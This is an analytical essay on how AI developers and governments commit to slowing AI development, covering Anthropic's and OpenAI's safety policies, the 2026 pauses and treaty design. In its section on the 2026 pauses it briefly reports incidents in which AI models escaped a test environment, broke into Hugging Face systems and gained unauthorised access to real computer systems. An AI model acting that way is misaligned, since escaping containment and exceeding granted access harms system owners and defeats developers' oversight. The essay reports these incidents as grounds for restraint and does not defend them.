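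Logs of computing use may be harder to fake. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) gives an example in which a slowdown cuts the share of a company's computing power spent on improving capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent. Dean and Larsen think their basic method could not verify this cut if a company were determined to cheat, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points, inspectors could easily detect a company that had not slowed down at all. This works only where inspectors have access. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its computing power without better tracking of the chips and their users.

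How much the visibility of breaches matters depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a power that trusts its rival has nothing to gain by cheating, even in secret, so better visibility helps mainly by raising confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint depends on the rival noticing a breach. With T at 5, the minimum δ needed for restraint rises from 1/3 to 0.83 if a breach stays hidden for five further rounds. A convention among patient powers could survive some delay in detection, but not breaches that stay hidden until they have decided the contest.

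### When the limit is meant to end

Most proposals to limit AI development are temporary, because a permanent limit would also mean losing the benefits. Finke examined how earlier international agreements could end, looking at treaties that included those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the ozone layer. The treaties mainly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave, and none specified what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to lapse.

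A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it creates a known last round. Restraint that rests only on future retaliation then fails in that round and, by backward induction, in every earlier one. In a stag hunt, restraint can in theory hold through the last round, but Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to expire would use the remaining time to prepare. Lorica reports a similar worry at Anthropic that developers could use a limit on pretraining to find better training methods. These preparations give developers a head start in any race that follows, so T rises as the date approaches, and a stag hunt can become a prisoner's dilemma shortly before the limit ends.

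When the limit ends on a safety condition that developers must meet, not on a fixed date, no one knows in advance which round will be the last. If the chance of meeting the condition is 20 per cent in each round, δ can be as high as 0.8, well above the 1/3 needed to deter cheating when T is 5. But once everyone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the limit will end after the current round, δ falls to 0.2 and retaliation no longer deters cheating. Raising the limit in small steps, as Finke envisages, would help, because a power that cheated on one step would still have later steps to lose.

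Finke recommends a first phase of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw with four months' notice. The notice period helps sustain a convention because it gives the other states time to respond, which reduces the gain from leaving first.

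Finke chose a notice period of four months partly because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre took about that long. But a state that had secretly accumulated better training methods would not need to build a new data centre, and could be well ahead as soon as its notice expired.

Countries can still leave a treaty that has no end date. The 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences was meant to last indefinitely, but it allowed withdrawal after "extraordinary events". The United States left in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Such a clause would be easy to invoke in an AI agreement, because a government's view of the risks and benefits could change within months.

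## Conditional and unconditional pledges by AI developers and governments

Governments have not yet agreed on the kind of expiring limit Finke describes, and the most specific promises of restraint in AI have come from its developers. Some of these promises hold whatever rivals do, while others, called competitor-contingent commitments, apply only if rivals act in a stated way or lag behind.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

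Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It was the first company to publish such a framework. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 others that have followed.

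Anthropic's promise always had an exception. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception to let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

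On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. The company still promises some safeguards whatever its rivals do, including its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. The most demanding safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry.

Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite also changed Anthropic's default. The default used to be strict safeguards, which Anthropic would relax if rivals lacked them. Now it is looser safeguards, which Anthropic would tighten if rivals did the same or if it had a clear lead. The two rules give similar results when Anthropic knows what its rivals are doing, but not when it is unsure. Suppose Anthropic acts on a belief about rivals only when it is at least 90 per cent confident, and it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they have strong safeguards. It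 would then keep strict safeguards under the old rule but not under the new one.

### Is it worse to stop alone?

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, so their results were weak grounds for persuading others to act. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and away from regulation. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards alone. RAND had described its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

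The central argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Fortune (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said at the time that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

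This claim goes further than saying that restraint is bad for business, because it implies that even a developer that cares only about safety should not pause alone. Like the replacement excuse, it will not persuade anyone who thinks that building the system is wrong in itself. For everyone else, it holds only if rivals are less careful, are close enough to take the lead, and would not slow down in response to the pause. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

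Williams and Freund think a pause would probably have had some influence, because it would have credibly signaled that the risks were serious and could have prompted action on the collective problem. They think a report that admits a high risk while justifying a release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They argue that a company that believes in the collective-action problem should push harder for regulation.

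Even so, their view ended up fairly positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have had serious consequences for the company. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, including some models that it uses only internally.

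Mowshowitz is much more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objects that nothing in the new policy stops Anthropic from releasing a model it considers unsafe, and that Anthropic could change its mind again about the promises that remain.

Both sides have a point. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, the rewritten policy is a better guide to its behaviour. But a convention depends on what rivals expect, and even an untested promise could have given them some reason to expect restraint.

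### Three scenarios

The remaining part of the promise to delay is in an appendix to the policy. It applies to "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The first two rows below are scenarios from the appendix, and the third covers cases they leave out.

| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model | Promise |
|---|---|
| **It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one** | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
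| **It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk** | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| **A competitor is close and has weak safeguards, or Anthropic cannot tell** | None |

A third scenario in the appendix applies at any level of capability. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

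Restraint requires little sacrifice in the first scenario because no rival is close enough to take advantage of it. The second scenario is a promise to show restraint if everyone else does, as in a stag hunt. In the third scenario, the payoff for restraining alone (S) is at its lowest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where it has not promised to, and it added wording to this effect in April 2026. This wording leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

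The standard of evidence in the second scenario is high. If there are four competitors acting independently, and "strong evidence" means being 90 per cent sure that all of them have contained the risk, Anthropic must be about 97 per cent sure of each. Even if every developer adopted the same clause, each could wait for evidence of the others' safeguards while they waited for evidence of its own. Anthropic says it intends to invest in demonstrating its safety to others, which is one way to avoid this deadlock.

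### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, observed or expected, that plausibly owes a lot to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

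It is unclear whether this triggered the promises to delay. The term "highly capable" applies only to models, and a day earlier Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. But the first scenario also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the company's expectations could satisfy that half of the condition.

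The other half concerns competitors and is much harder to satisfy. OpenAI had reported rapid progress in its own research in August, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor was close. It would also have struggled to show that every such competitor had contained the risk, since OpenAI was still looking for more evidence that its models were safe. On the public evidence, meeting the threshold most likely did not require Anthropic to delay. The filing said only that Anthropic was "evaluating the implications". When Zinner looked two days later, the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was a risk report from August, so version 3.4 of the policy, dated 8 July, was apparently still in force.

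The threshold also triggers other plans that don't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic intends to keep comprehensive records of its AI development and have AI search them for threats, to test its models' alignment systematically, and to fund ambitious security research.

Anthropic also decides for itself when it has crossed the threshold. In August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. Anthropic had revised the definition of the threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it is dramatically faster than it would have been without AI.

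Faster research also makes a small lead more valuable, which increases the temptation to proceed. Yet the promise to delay in the first scenario lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which is when restraint would be hardest.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, in April 2025. OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "more protective".

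Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism. It does permit a race to the bottom in which each developer weakens its safeguards but stays slightly safer than the last one to do so. But it is narrower than the exception Anthropic had adopted six months earlier, because it applies only after a rival has released a system, whereas Anthropic could act on a belief that a rival was about to cross a threshold. A release is public, so OpenAI would find it harder to justify an adjustment with a mistaken or convenient suspicion. OpenAI must also announce any adjustment, which gives other developers a chance to respond.

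In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. In August, the company said it would revise the framework, mainly because the dangers now arose during training as well as after release.

### The pauses of 2026

In *When AI Builds Itself*, a report published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their successors within two years. It called on the leading developers to slow down or temporarily pause, and said it would expect to slow down itself if others verifiably did. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Fortune contrasted the call with the promise Anthropic had dropped in February. But making the call was consistent with dropping the promise,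 since in both cases Anthropic was willing to stop only if others did too.

The statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* says all the frontier companies joined forces to sign it. Anthropic says some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for greater coordination, which commits the company to less than signing as a company would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's October filing to mean that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would do the rest only if the whole industry did.

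OpenAI was the first to announce a pause. In July its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Then, on 7 August, it said that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework, and it slowed the release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains what it had stopped:

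- It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.
- Many other uses of Astra in research remained paused until they met stricter security requirements.

OpenAI did not mention stopping pretraining, the first stage of training. It gave its own incident, Astra's abilities and its internal progress as reasons for the pause, which it did not make conditional on anyone else's conduct. It also estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing needed for whatever it monitored by about 20 per cent. The extra computing is needed for as long as the monitoring continues, so it may be a better sign of commitment than a pause that had already ended.

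Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. But on 31 August it disclosed pauses of its own. Nolan (2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), however, it paused only the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and some tests of hacking ability. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August.

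Anthropic attributed its pauses to incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The evidence doesn't support the view that one company paused in response to the other's restraint, but OpenAI's disclosure in July did prompt the investigation in which Anthropic found some of those incidents. Each company then had reason to think its own work was more dangerous, and would have had that reason even if the other had not slowed down.

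Anthropic's post also describes an earlier slowdown. In April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month to repair faults, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If its rivals didn't know about this at the time, it can't have been an attempt to persuade them to show restraint.

On 30 November both companies went further. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Hours later, OpenAI called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks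 before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

Developers have therefore accepted delays of a few weeks without waiting for their rivals, and made longer ones conditional. This fits the payoffs, since a developer that stops for two weeks loses little even if nobody joins it, while one that stops for a year could lose its place at the frontier. These short pauses are thus weak evidence of how any developer would behave if restraint put it at a serious disadvantage.

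### Wrong, or too dangerous?

A developer may refuse to build a system because it thinks the risk is too high or because it thinks building the system is wrong. Suppose the developer would gain 3 by proceeding. If it puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent and counts the catastrophe as a loss of 40, the expected loss is 4, so it holds back. If a new safety method reduces its estimate to 5 per cent, the expected loss falls to 2 and it proceeds. A developer that counts the wrong of building the system as a loss of 4 would hold back at either estimate.

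The August pauses followed incidents that raised the companies' estimates of the danger, and most of the work resumed once they had improved their safeguards, as expected of restraint based on risk. This is a reasonable way to run a laboratory, but it does not protect against a developer that wrongly persuades itself that its system is safe.

OpenAI's November post is harder to classify as conditional or unconditional. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. That sounds like a moral limit, especially as they add that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. But they would also relax the limits as confidence in safety grows, so their objection is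 largely to the risk.

The same ambiguity affects calls for a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Better evidence of safety could satisfy the first condition, but the second is about consent and could remain unmet even if there were no risk. Somebody who thought superintelligence wrong under any circumstances would want an unconditional ban.

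Public opinion is even less specific. Most Americans in the Pew survey said AI was advancing too quickly, but they may say so because they fear an accident, fear for their jobs, or think nobody has the right to make such a decision for everyone else. To find out how much of this is moral conviction, a survey would have to ask whether people would still object if experts agreed the technology was safe, or if China was going to build it anyway.

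Resignations look like better evidence, because people who resign give something up. Axios lists several senior people who left OpenAI's safety and ethics work before the August pause, but doesn't give their reasons. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. If so, employees' concerns can restrain a company whose leaders don't fully share them. Even someone who resigns in public protest may not object to building the technology. Jan Leike objected to how OpenAI was building AI when he resigned as co-head of one of its safety teams in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products. Within weeks he had joined Anthropic, which was building the same kind of system.

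An earlier protest at Google was closer to an objection in principle. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. They argued that Google should not be in the business of war, an objection that did not depend on whether the software was safe. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

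| Pledge | Does it depend on rivals? | Does it depend on the estimated risk? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's pause (2023)** | Only in an extreme emergency | Yes |
| **OpenAI's safeguards (2025)** | Yes, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Yes |
| **Anthropic's promises to delay (2026)** | Yes | Yes |
| **Google's rule on weapons (2018)** | No | No |

### What Trump and Xi said about human control

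Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account of the talks called on both countries to keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two sides had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

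An unwritten understanding can still restrain rivals, as the limits in the Korean War did, but each side in that war knew which acts would cross the line and could see whether the other had committed them. Nobody has said publicly what counts as human involvement. It could mean that a commander studies each target, or that a commander approves a list of hundreds in a minute, and neither government could easily tell from outside which the other was doing. Xi and President Biden had been clearer in November 2024, when both governments' written accounts of their meeting affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

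Neither the American nor the Chinese account made human control conditional on the other side's conduct. These unconditional promises show less restraint than they appear to, because a government that believes it controls its AI gives up nothing by promising to keep doing so, and neither leader promised to slow AI development.

### Promises that payoffs have tested

Anthropic has kept one demanding promise from its original policy. In May 2025 it put in place stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for its more capable models without waiting for its rivals. It later described the cost as reasonable. But that month it also narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that the threats in question did not warrant it. In March it had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each further level in advance. Obsolete's *Anthropic is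 Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argues that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises by releasing Claude 4 Opus in May.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the promise would have required a pause. It expected restraint to demand a much greater sacrifice at higher levels of capability, especially if rivals carried on. It published the change and its reasons, but rivals cannot rely much on a promise that its maker can withdraw when it expects the sacrifice to grow.

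Google's rule on weapons made no exception for what rivals did, but Google removed it in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI research, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead. The employees who had objected in 2018 may have kept their convictions, but they did not control the rule.

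The clauses that mention competitors are still largely untested. OpenAI did not invoke its clause in August, when it was strengthening its safeguards. Anthropic has not yet announced a delay under its appendix, and the postponement until January is a separate decision. That postponement could still be tested if a rival releases a much stronger model before the six weeks end.
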